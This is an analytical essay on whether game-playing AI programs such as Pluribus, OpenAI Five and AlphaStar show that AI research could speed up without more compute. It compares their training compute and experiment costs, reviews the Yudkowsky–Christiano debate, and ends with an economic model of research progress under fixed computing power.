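Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations on AlphaStar in a simplified setting, with one map and one race, and limited reinforcement learning to 10¹⁰ steps, roughly a tenth or a twentieth of what each agent had in the full run. On the scale used for the ratings below, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| What the team added | Measure | Without | With |
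|---|---|---|---|
| Human data, in all the ways the team used it | Rating | 149 | 1,540 |
| Both kinds of exploiter | Rating | 1,540 | 1,824 |
| Four changes to the network's design | Wins against the elite computer opponent | 0% | 87% |
| Two changes to the learning rule | Average win rate against fixed opponents | 49% | 82% |
| The opponent's view of the game, used in training only | Average win rate against fixed opponents | 22% | 82% |

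The program trained without human data played worse than the "very easy" opponent. Imitation without reinforcement learning scored 936, so at this scale human data contributed more than all the self-play that followed. A longer run without human data might have caught up, but the experiments ended too early to show whether it would.

One gain came from the simple change of letting the part of the network that estimates who is winning see both sides of the game during training. The finished program does not use that part, so it can play without seeing the opponent's side. Other gains came from existing ideas. Adding a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, raised the win rate against the elite opponent from 36% to 71%.

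The premise that known methods won at larger scale is therefore only partly true of AlphaStar. Compute mattered, since the program's average standing rose from the top 16% of players after imitation to the top 0.5% after 27 days of league training and the top 0.15% after 44 days. But the same compute would have produced a much weaker player without these ideas.

Re-solving allowed Pluribus to manage with a very small training run, whereas AlphaStar's league made good use of a large one. Nine of the league's twelve agents, which used three-quarters of the training hardware, were trained only to find weaknesses. Human data was AlphaStar's only clear substitute for compute, because it spared the program a search that self-play might never have completed.

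Researchers are still looking for ways to play StarCraft with less computing power. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) lists heavy computing demands as a challenge. In *JEV-Star* (2026), the language model GPT-6 plans while a much cheaper model helps to play, at an estimated $2.83 to $4.52 a game on the harder settings tested. That low figure covers compute used during play but not the training of GPT-6. Even GPT-4, from 2023, took about 190 times as much training compute as AlphaStar, by Epoch AI's estimates. The *JEV-Star* games were also played at set difficulty levels, so they are weak evidence about Grandmaster play.

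### Poker and esports on one scale

Comparing the computing power used for Pluribus and OpenAI Five requires converting both figures to FLOP. OpenAI's figure is the more certain one. Berner and colleagues reported 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 86,400 seconds, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

That count covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the run's cost. Another 30% went to the GPUs that chose actions, 30% to the CPUs that ran the games and 10% to everything else. If the other machines did as many operations per dollar, the whole system used about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. This is probably too high, because CPUs do fewer operations per dollar.

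Pluribus took 12,400 core hours, or about 45 million core seconds, and its makers did not count operations. Epoch AI gives 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which implies 1.5 billion operations per core per second. Its figure for Libratus is 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 15 million core hours, which implies about 10 billion, though both programs learned in much the same way on ordinary processors. The figures also don't all use the same unit, because Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the database counts whole-number operations instead of floating-point ones for some older systems.

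According to *Let's Read*, an online commentary on the Pluribus paper, the chip used in live play was Intel's Haswell E5-2695 v3. If the training server had similar cores, each core could do at most about 37 billion operations a second (2.3 billion cycles a second times 16 operations a cycle).

| Assumed operations per core per second | Pluribus total (FLOP) | OpenAI Five's multiple, network updates only | OpenAI Five's multiple, whole system |
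|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000,000 | 3,400,000 |
| 10 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 150,000 | 490,000 |
| 37 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 41,000 | 140,000 |

The gap is between 40,000-fold and 3.4 million-fold. The bottom row is unlikely because learning from regret involves a lot of looking up and storing numbers, which keeps a processor far below its theoretical maximum speed. The most plausible gap is between 150,000-fold and a million-fold. Every multiple would be about five times smaller if measured against OpenAI's later retraining run, which used a fifth as much compute.

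On Epoch AI's figures, training AlphaStar took 1.7 million times as many operations as training Pluribus, but the gap in cost is much narrower. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating AlphaStar's training would cost $3.2 million at 2022 cloud prices, about 22,500 times the $144 for Pluribus. That estimate leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the games, and it uses standard prices, while the Pluribus figure uses discounted ones. Much of the difference between the two gaps arises because specialised chips do far more operations per dollar than the processors Pluribus used.

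Much of the difference in compute between Pluribus and OpenAI Five also exists between two poker programs. Libratus played an easier game than Pluribus but used 1,200 times as many core hours, and OpenAI Five used only about 120 times as much compute as Libratus.

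## What it cost to find the methods

The 15 million core hours usually given for Libratus are the total for the whole project, while the 12,400 given for Pluribus cover only the final run. About half of the Libratus total was used for experiments.

### Libratus's 25 million core hours

The 15 million figure dates from shortly before the January 2017 match. Spice's *Upping the Ante* reported it for Carnegie Mellon and added that the computing would continue up to and during the contest. After the match, Communications of the ACM gave a total of about 25 million, which it described as computing during play and overnight. Libratus could not have used that much in the 20 days of the match. It had about 600 machines of the Bridges supercomputer during that time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, and with 28 cores each they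 could supply at most about 8 million core hours.

The breakdown comes from Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, a two-page paper of 2017:

| Purpose | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Building the smaller game and computing the blueprint | 6 million |
| Re-solving during play | 3 million |
| Overnight improvement | 3 million |

These figures count all 28 cores of each machine, although Libratus ran on only 14 of them because memory access limited its speed. Counting only the cores it used halves the total to about 12 million core-hours and the blueprint to about 3 million.

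On a like-for-like comparison, Libratus's blueprint took between 240 and 480 times as many core hours as Pluribus's, not 1,200 times. Live play took more compute than the usual figure of 1,400 cores suggests, because Carnegie Mellon reports that figure for a single game and Libratus could play eight at once. Re-solving used half as much compute as the blueprint.

Brown and Sandholm have not published a similar breakdown for Pluribus. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess* reports that they "essentially started over" for the six-player game, but the program's search and its way of skipping bad actions grew out of earlier work, including Libratus. If all of Libratus's experiments are counted toward Pluribus, Pluribus's experiment compute was about 1,000 times its final-run compute. That ratio is too high, since some of the 13 million core hours must have gone on evaluating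 parts that Pluribus did not reuse, but leaving out Libratus's experiments entirely would make it too low.

Even 13 million core hours would cost only about $150,000 at the price per core hour that made Pluribus's run cost $144. If each core managed about 10 billion operations a second, the entire Libratus project, including the match, took roughly a seventieth of the compute that OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five. So poker's ideas took little experiment compute by the standards of esports, but not compared with the final run.

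### What OpenAI's second run measured

The difference in compute between OpenAI Five's two training runs indicates how much it took to find the training method. The original run used about 770 petaflop/s-days, and a later run from scratch, which Berner and colleagues called Rerun, used about 150. The other 620 petaflop/s-days, four-fifths of the original, went to training under conditions that the team later abandoned: older releases of the game, a network less than a third of the final size, and less information about the state of play.

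Very little of this was a separate experiment whose result the team recorded before moving on. The team made its changes to a program that was already training, so the original run was both the experiment and the product. Starting again after each of more than twenty changes could have taken over 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times what OpenAI used. That estimate is too high, since early versions would have needed less training and the team would have made fewer changes. Still, the idea of changing the program without restarting its training, called surgery, saved a great deal of experiment compute.

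The 620 figure excludes the separate trials, such as the week-long tests of batch size and the short run with 80 heroes, and whatever the team had learned before June 2018. It also counts only the processors that updated the network, not those that played the games. It is therefore a low estimate of the compute used to find the recipe, and the esports premise that learning how to scale took a great deal of experiment compute still holds.

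Nobody could have trained Rerun in June 2018, because its settings came from the original run. An automated researcher starting then would have had to guess them.

### Ideas that waited for years

The ideas behind Libratus were up to ten years old when it won. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* traces learning from regret to a 2007 paper by Zinkevich and colleagues, and the faster version that samples hands to a 2009 paper by Lanctot and colleagues. In 2014, Burch, Johanson and Bowling published safe re-solving, which protects a program against opponents who depart from its blueprint strategy.

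Safe re-solving then went unused in practice for three years. It was designed only to save storage, by letting a program rebuild part of a strategy when needed instead of keeping it in memory. In direct matches it did substantially worse than unsafe re-solving, in which the program assumes that the opponent follows the blueprint.

The early safe methods were too cautious. They prevented the opponent from gaining anything with any possible hand, even a seven and a two of different suits, which a sensible opponent would have folded at the start. Libratus guarded less against hands that the opponent could hold only after making a mistake. It also used realistic estimates of each hand's value instead of the older methods' upper limits.

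Brown and Sandholm needed only small games to show that unsafe re-solving is dangerous. They compared it with safe re-solving in three reduced versions of poker, and the safe method cut exploitability at least fourfold in all of them. The unsafe method did better in one game, with an exploitability of 5.5 units a hand against 22.6 for the safe method, but in another it raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41 to 397. Testing only that first game would have made the unsafe method look like the better choice. Libratus still used the unsafe method for one step, on first reaching the third betting round, because that method needs less stored information.

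None of these changes required a faster computer. Claudico, which lost in 2015, used 2 to 3 million core hours, at least 160 times as many as Pluribus's training run four years later. It ran on the Blacklight supercomputer, which the Pittsburgh centre retired in August 2015, according to *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker* (Feldman, 2017). The hardware for Pluribus therefore existed at least four years before the method did, and probably much earlier. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the $144 training run would have cost about $9,000 in 2007, though live play would have needed a larger machine than the one Pluribus used.

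It is less clear whether Libratus had to wait for Bridges, which was 33 times as fast as Blacklight. Sandholm told Spice that his team was "pushing on the supercomputer like crazy". But DeepStack beat professionals a few weeks earlier, and preparing it took hardly more computing than the losing Claudico had used. The comparison is not exact, because DeepStack's opponents were weaker than Claudico's. Burch and Bowling, who had published safe re-solving in 2014, were on the DeepStack team, which also suggests that what mattered was knowing the method.

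Nobody exploited re-solving sooner, likely because the annual contest, which Brown remembers as a competition in scaling, rewarded beating other programs, and safe re-solving had looked weak at that. But Microsoft's summary of a talk about the Carnegie Mellon group's work credits the contest with much of the progress in solving such games over nine years. The contest may have sped up the development of the learning methods that produce blueprints while giving teams little reason to try anything else. More researchers, human or automated, could have shortened that kind of delay, since it only took someone willing to work on an unpopular method.

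OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions only about two years after its learning algorithm appeared. Most of that time went to compute and the engineering needed to use it.

### Testing against people

Poker researchers were also limited by testing, because they could find out how good a program was against people only by having it play people. More ideas or more chips would have eased this limit only in part.

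Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that before the 2015 match he knew Claudico was the strongest poker program in the world but had "no idea" how it would do against four of the top ten players. Claudico lost by a large margin, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. For the rematch, Sandholm and the professionals agreed to play 1.5 times as many hands. He gave Libratus a 50-50 chance, according to Fortune (2017), and it won by a wide margin. The performance of the best earlier programs had been a poor guide to these results.

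Paying professionals to test Pluribus cost nearly 350 times as much as training it. In the match with five humans, Brown and Sandholm paid each professional between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, or around $1 on average, which comes to about $50,000 for five players over 10,000 hands. They also used a statistical method that cut the variance about ninefold, so the 10,000 hands gave as much information as about 90,000 ordinary ones.

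Suppose Brown and Sandholm had wanted to test whether one feature of Pluribus was worth 20 units a hand. With the variance they observed, they would have needed about 125,000 hands with the feature and 125,000 without it for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. At the same pay, those hands would have cost $1.25 million. The professionals played about 180 hands an hour, typically for four hours a day, so the test would have taken nearly a year. Brown and Sandholm therefore had good reason to estimate the value of each innovation rather than measure it.

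Matches between programs avoid the professionals' fees but can take a lot of computing. Libratus needed 50 machines for each game, and Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, ruled out further matches against other programs partly for that reason. Such matches also lack the scrutiny the professionals gave Libratus when they studied together during the 20-day match to find weaknesses in its play.

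Testing against people was easier for esports AI teams than for poker AI teams, because luck matters less in esports and many people play online. OpenAI collected thousands of public games in four days, and DeepMind needed only 90 online games to rank AlphaStar.

Automated researchers would not make professional poker players play any faster, but they might need those players less if they found better substitutes, like the ninefold reduction in variance or the algorithm that searches a program for mistakes. Where no good substitute exists, research would go only as fast as the people doing the testing, however many computer chips the company owned.

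### How much compute better judgement could save

Companies that build language models also use most of their development compute for work other than the final training run. The table compares the game projects with Denain and Wu's estimates for these companies, which for OpenAI cover 2024. The last column gives the gain available to a researcher with perfect foresight, who could skip every experiment and use all the compute for the final run.

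| Project | Final run's share of development compute | Largest gain from perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus, excluding the match | 32% | 3-fold |
| OpenAI Five | 19% | 5-fold |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4-fold |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8-fold |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 10-fold |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The company shares measure spending, and they count synthetic data as development although some of it feeds the final runs, so the gains in the last three rows are probably too high. The figure for OpenAI Five is too low because it omits the separate trials.

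Even so, the table puts a rough upper limit on what automated researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. If they needed no experiments at all, OpenAI's final runs could have been about ten times as large on the same budget. That would be a big advance, but it could happen only once, because nobody can save more than the whole experiment budget.

A software-only takeoff would need continuing gains from methods that reduce the compute a final run requires. Pluribus's blueprint took hundreds of times fewer core hours than Libratus's, even though Pluribus played a harder game. Choosing better settings for Libratus could not have saved that much, and the experiments that led to the saving probably used far more compute than Pluribus's blueprint run.

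## How far games can stand for AI research

The third premise of each argument applies a result from games to AI research. In the poker argument, the premise is that AI research contains undiscovered ideas like those behind Pluribus. In the esports argument, it is that the improvements that matter in AI research can be detected only at large scale. The games support either premise only to the extent that they resemble the work AI companies now do, which is mostly building language models.

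### What made poker open to insight

Four features of poker let researchers show that a good idea works without using much compute. The rules are short and exact. A program can simulate the game quickly and perfectly, including what any other action would have earned. In two-player zero-sum games, learning from regret provably approaches an equilibrium. Researchers can also build miniature versions of the game and calculate exactly how far a strategy falls short of perfect play.

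Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used all four in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the regret-learning rule. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. Each candidate rule ran for 1,000 rounds on four tiny games, two of them forms of poker, and was scored by its exact exploitability. The best rule then ranked in the top three on all 18 games of a wider set and had the lowest exploitability on 15. Its most valuable change was a simple one, leaving the first 500 rounds out of the final average, much as Pluribus gave little weight to its early hands.

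Even in these conditions, the search overfit a little to its small tests, because the language model had added complications that suited the four games used for scoring. When Li and colleagues cut the rule down to its three main parts, its typical exploitability rose about sixfold on those four games but fell by about a quarter on games outside the search.

| Feature | Poker | Dota 2 | Language-model research |
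|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes, and short | Yes, but in hundreds of thousands of lines of code | Only for tasks with checkable answers |
| Fast, perfect simulator | Yes | Perfect but slow | No, short of training the model |
| Theory with guarantees | For two players | Not for the learning method OpenAI used | No |
| Small versions with a known best score | Yes | No | Small models, but no known best score |

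Games and AI research differ most in what researchers can simulate. A poker researcher simulates a game, but a language-model researcher who wants to know how a training run will turn out can only be sure by doing the run. Researchers use smaller runs as stand-ins, and *Whether better methods show themselves in small experiments* examines how far they can trust those runs.

Tasks differ in how clear their rules are. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but it has no fixed rules for judging an essay. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training a language model to reason, reports that the method depended heavily on a reliable reward signal. Brown, who now works on reasoning models at OpenAI, thinks people make too much of this requirement. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he pointed to OpenAI's Deep Research, which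 writes long reports well even though nobody has an easy test for a good report.

Self-play's theoretical guarantee matters less than it seems, since Pluribus won at six-player poker, which the guarantee doesn't cover. But Brown warned that self-play outside two-player zero-sum games can produce "really weird behavior", and gave mathematics as an example.

A less obvious handicap is that language model research has no known best score. A poker researcher whose strategy has an exploitability of 100 units knows that there are 100 units left to gain. Nobody knows how well a language model trained with a given amount of compute could predict text, so when an idea fails, researchers can't tell whether the idea was bad or there was little left to gain.

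On all four counts, language-model research looks more like Dota 2 than like poker, which favours the esports argument. But some of the work is done in conditions close to poker's. Making a calculation run faster on a company's chips is one example, because the answer must stay the same and the gain can be timed.

### Whether poker's structure explains the low cost

Pluribus needed little computing partly because of better ideas, and not only because poker is easy to learn. Claudico played a game with the same convenient features and used far more computing than Pluribus's training run, but lost. Since both programs benefited from those features, they can't by themselves explain why the computing needed fell, though they may well explain why it could fall so far.

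Stratego is a better test, because poker's methods do not work on it. It is a board wargame in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to track each one, but Stratego's pieces have over 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, which reached the top three on one online platform but stayed below the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Ataraxos's main training run used about 1/500 as much compute as DeepNash's.

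The main new idea concerned the size of the learning steps. Programs that learn hidden-information games by self-play tend to cycle through the same strategies. Early in training, Ataraxos made large changes to its play but was heavily penalized whenever it became too predictable. The researchers reduced the penalty and the size of the changes together as training went on.

Better ideas explain only part of the 500-fold saving. Ataraxos played about 1/30 as many games as DeepNash, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 from more efficient processing of each game. Part of that factor came from a simulator that ran on graphics processors and was designed for 10 million board updates a second. Another part came from training only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which cut the time per round of learning by a factor of about 2.5.

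Go has a similar history. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, who trained in robotics, writes that David Wu's open-source program KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from nothing by a factor of 40. He isn't sure whether KataGo is stronger than DeepMind's programs.

Of the games that need little compute, Generals.io is the closest to StarCraft. It is an online strategy game in which players move armies around a grid and see only the squares near their own. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on four graphics processors for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its training used no human games, no league of opponents and no reward except for winning or losing. All of this seems to weaken the esports argument.

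But the game takes much less computation to run than StarCraft. The board has at most 23 squares a side, and the new simulator runs more than 40 million turns a second on one chip, about 4,900 times the peak speed of the previous one. The program still could not learn from a standard start, because a beginner moving at random almost never finds the enemy base. Straka and colleagues had to start it with the two bases a few squares apart and widen the gap as it improved. The game's structure contributed at least as much to their result as new ideas did.

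A game's structure also affects how much compute it needs after methods have improved. Ataraxos's main run used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, which would total 10²² FLOP at their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Even if the chips averaged a tenth of that speed, the run took between 600 and 15,000 times as many operations as Pluribus's. Better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given game, but much of the difference between games comes from their structure.

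The poker argument's third premise is therefore plausible. Savings of this size also occur in games that lack poker's advantages, and in language models, though there only while compute was growing. But the savings in Stratego and Go came after someone else's expensive program had shown what was possible.

### How the cases were chosen

Arguments based on Pluribus, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar suffer from selection bias, because these programs are famous for winning and their makers publicized them. Failed ideas that needed little compute are rarely publicized. Claudico is an exception, since Carnegie Mellon had to play its match in public. A sample of winners can't be used to estimate how many new ideas fail for each one that works, and a company would need to know that to decide how to use a fixed stock of chips.

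Facebook and OpenAI also chose which lessons to draw from their own systems, with Facebook emphasizing small budgets and OpenAI emphasizing scale. Both lessons are fair, but a lab with thousands of processors is more likely to attempt a project that needs them.

How much a game seems to depend on compute also changes over time. Mastering Go seemed to require a lot of compute in 2017, but much less after KataGo. Training a strong Stratego AI cost millions of dollars in 2022 and a few thousand in 2025. Dota 2 and StarCraft II may still seem to depend on compute partly because few people have much reason to repeat those wins for less money.

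Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the term "reference class tennis" for a debate in which each side brings its own comparisons. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress include AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and nuclear weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual change, prefers comparisons with chess programs, ships and the growth of the world economy.

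Evidence from many technologies is harder to fit to a preferred conclusion than evidence from a few games. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess, for example, equaled a little over five years. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and finds no convincing reason to expect one in AI. This bears more on advances the size of Pluribus than on takeoff itself, since a takeoff could consist of many small improvements that come faster and faster.

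*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has the most relevant sample. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in training two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that took significant resources, that compute doubled every year, as the esports argument would lead one to expect. He nevertheless concludes that caps on compute would be unlikely, by themselves, to slow innovation dramatically. His list also omits failed ideas, because it covers only those used in successful models.

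### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky was struck that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and become stronger. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. No AI had been improving itself in that time, so he concluded that rapid gains did not require self-improvement.

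For this to support a software-only takeoff, the gain had to come from better design and not from more compute. Yudkowsky mentioned that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", Google's specialised AI chips, but that is the hardware the finished program plays on. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master as the first AI systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as anything before them. The LessWrong commenter alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, puts AlphaStar's training compute at about the same level. AlphaGo Zero's final training run was therefore comparable in compute to those of the esports programs. Yudkowsky allowed that Google's private supply of chips might be why nobody else could build such a program.

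His inference also depended on Go being a fair sample of abilities in general, which Hanson disputed. Hanson wrote that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that systems with broad abilities would need complicated combinations of tools, so the discovery of another tool was little evidence of how soon they would arrive.

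Hanson's reply depended on broad ability staying complicated, and that has not held up well, since a single network design, the transformer, now handles language, images and speech. He did better on compute. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 with later events, finds Hanson more accurate on this point because progress after 2012 came with rapidly growing compute. This is good evidence that researchers used the compute they had, but weaker evidence about what they would have done without it.

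In a written discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano tried to estimate how much of the progress in computer Go came from compute and how much from better methods. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to make a game even. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 1980. He estimated that DeepMind's best program ended up 7 to 10 stones ahead of this trend and attributed about 3 of them to compute. That leaves 4 to 7 stones, more than half of the lead, for better methods.

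He then repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and the usual pace was about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five. After he allowed for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, his best guess was that Go was about ten years ahead of schedule.

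These figures are rough estimates, and the 3 stones in particular are a judgement. The larger problem is that adding up stones treats method and compute as separate contributions. AlphaGo Zero's method produced its results in a training run of unprecedented size, and no one knows how many stones it would have gained with a tenth of the compute.

Christiano's explanation of the jump may be more useful than his numbers. He argued that very few people had been working on Go, and that progress tends to be fast in areas that have received little attention. The same was true of poker, a small field where safe re-solving went unused for three years. AI companies now employ thousands of people to look for improvements, so fewer ideas of that size should remain unexploited, unless a large field can overlook them too.

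### Thinking time

The idea that a program should think before it acts is the one clear transfer from poker to language models, and language model research, though a large field, was slow to adopt it.

Brown had found that a few seconds of search improved a poker AI as much as making its model enormously larger, and he looked for a method that would work more generally. His Stanford lecture traces the steps towards one. In 2022, researchers showed that language models do better if prompted to write out their reasoning. Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer also helped. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, though the gain levelled off before 100 attempts. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, went further because reinforcement learning had trained it to reason at length before answering. Brown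 says that o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

Only the principle behind re-solving carried over from poker to language models. The method itself needs exact rules and a complete list of the hands an opponent might hold, and a language model has neither.

Thinking before acting needed hardly any scale in games such as poker, but in language models it had to wait for a good enough starting point. This difference explains why two of Brown's remarks about timing appear to conflict. TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI 'reasoning' models could've arrived decades ago* (2025) reports him saying that some kinds of reasoning model could have come 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach. He was speaking on a panel at an Nvidia conference about his work on games.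 A few months later he told Latent Space that thinking helps only a model that is already fairly capable. With GPT-2 it would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not improve at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years.

It is unclear how early reasoning could have come. The interview's hosts summarized Brown's view as being that it could only have come after GPT-4, but his own words were less definite, and he thought it could have happened earlier than it did. GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so the threshold lies within a very wide range.

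DeepSeek's researchers encountered the threshold when they first tried reinforcement learning for reasoning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models made no meaningful gain on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A team that could afford only the small models would have had good reason to drop the idea, as the esports argument predicts.

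The threshold then fell. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that scored 56.4% on the AIME after the same kind of training. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained this way had scored 47.0%. Size was evidently not the only thing that mattered, and Xiaomi started from a different base model. An idea that is first shown to work at large scale can later work at a small one, although someone may have to pay for the large run to learn that it works.

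The history also supports the poker argument, because capable people underrated the idea when it was within reach. Brown had expected reasoning in language models to take a long time to work out, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him it might not be that hard. One colleague left OpenAI after the discovery but before the announcement, thinking it wasn't very important, and changed his mind when he saw how people at his new company reacted.

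Another lesson from games generalized poorly. AlphaGo Zero had done better without human data, and Brown recalls in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* that learning from scratch then dominated reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2021. But it did not work well in StarCraft, and grounding in human text turned out to be extremely important for language models. Go would have been a good guide to AI research on thinking time but a poor one on human data.

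### How far the games should shift an opinion

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research contains enough low-compute ideas to sustain a software-only takeoff, and then learns that a new method won at poker with little compute. Suppose also that such a win had a 60% chance of happening if AI research does contain enough of these ideas, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The two figures are close because poker's own features made a low-compute win fairly likely in either case. The win would then raise the person's estimate from 50% to about 55%.

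The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two chances, 60/50 = 1.2. Multiplying even odds by it gives odds of 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

Selection makes the shift smaller still. If researchers tackled five such games and everyone then talked about whichever took the least compute to win, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one low-compute win in five. That is 99% if the ideas exist (1 − 0.4⁵) and 97% if they don't (1 − 0.5⁵). The likelihood ratio drops to 1.02, and the probability that the ideas exist drops to about 50.5%. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are evidence in the other direction. If their combined likelihood ratio is 1/1.2, they exactly cancel Pluribus's ratio before the adjustment for selection.

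The inputs are invented, and a believer in takeoff would choose others. Yudkowsky and Christiano had this disagreement about Go. Yudkowsky kept saying that Christiano's gradual view should have made AlphaGo a surprise. Christiano denied it and asked for a prediction about something that had not happened yet. They were disputing the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of AlphaGo under the gradual view, and that is very hard to settle after the event.

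Getting from 50% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, or about twelve independent cases at 1.2 each. Games won't provide that many, because the best-known examples share methods and sometimes authors. A single strong test from AI research could be enough. Suppose a company held its chips fixed, counted every experiment, and announced in advance that it would look for repeated cuts in the compute needed to train a language model, each arriving sooner than the last. If the chance of finding them were 50% if takeoff is possible and 5% if it isn't, success would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and move an observer from 50% to 91%, while failure would move the observer down to about 34%.

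## Economic models of research with fixed computing power

Advocates and sceptics of a software-only takeoff both argue with a formula that economists use for factories. It gives the output from two inputs, and a number called ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. With K for compute, L for research labour and Y for the speed of AI progress, the formula is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

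If K, L and Y are set to 1 at their present levels, the weight α measures how much compute matters for small changes. When α is 0.5, a 1% increase in either compute or labour speeds progress up by about 0.5%. If ρ is 1, labour can replace compute at a fixed rate. Replacement gets harder as ρ falls, and once ρ is negative the scarcer input sets a ceiling on the speed of progress.

Suppose α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, and a company increases its research labour tenfold but keeps the same stock of chips. The labour term is 10^−0.2, or 0.63, and the compute term is 1. Their average is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. With a thousand times the labour, the labour term shrinks to 0.25 and progress is about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero, and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 0.5^−5,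 or 32.

The table shows the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and α at 0.5. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead of ρ. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
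| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Forethought counts a 100,000-fold software gain within a year as a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of recent software progress, from threefold to tenfold a year. At threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain takes ten and a half years, so achieving it in one year requires progress 10.5 times as fast as today's. At tenfold a year, it requires progress five times as fast. If ρ is −0.4, a 10.5-fold speedup is impossible and a fivefold speedup takes well over a thousand times today's labour. If ρ is −0.2, both are possible, and the 10.5-fold speedup takes about a thousand times today's labour. These calculations favour a takeoff because they ignore that ideas get harder to find.

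The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which gets less attention than ρ. With unlimited labour, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ). Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would make α about two-thirds. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling would then be about 7.6, compared with 32 if α were a half.

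### The objection from manufacturing

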